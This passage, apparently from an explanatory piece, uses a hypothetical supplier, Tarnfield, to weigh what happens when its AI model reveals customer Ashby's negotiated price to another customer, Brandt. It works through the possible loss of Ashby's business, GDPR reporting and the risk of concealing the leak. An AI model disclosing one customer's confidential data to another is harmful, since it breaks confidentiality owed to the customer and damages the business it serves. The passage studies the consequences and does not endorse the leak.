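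affected customers and as many unaffected ones to compare them with. A supplier with 300 customers could lose several because of a leak and never be able to prove it. A survey would be quicker, but customers who say they would leave don't always do so.

For a supplier like Tarnfield, the loss of one customer may matter more than any average. Suppose Ashby buys 5,000 seals a year at €31 each, which earns Tarnfield €35,000 after the cost of the seals. If Ashby learns that the assistant revealed Ashby's price to Brandt and switches to another supplier, Tarnfield loses that €35,000 every year, more than twice the €15,000 a year it would lose by cutting Brandt's price to match Ashby's.

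The GDPR wouldn't require Tarnfield to report a leaked company price, so Ashby might never find out. That gives Tarnfield a reason to stay silent, but silence is risky because Brandt's buyer also knows the price and may mention it to someone at Ashby. Ashby would then probably find the concealment harder to forgive than the leak.
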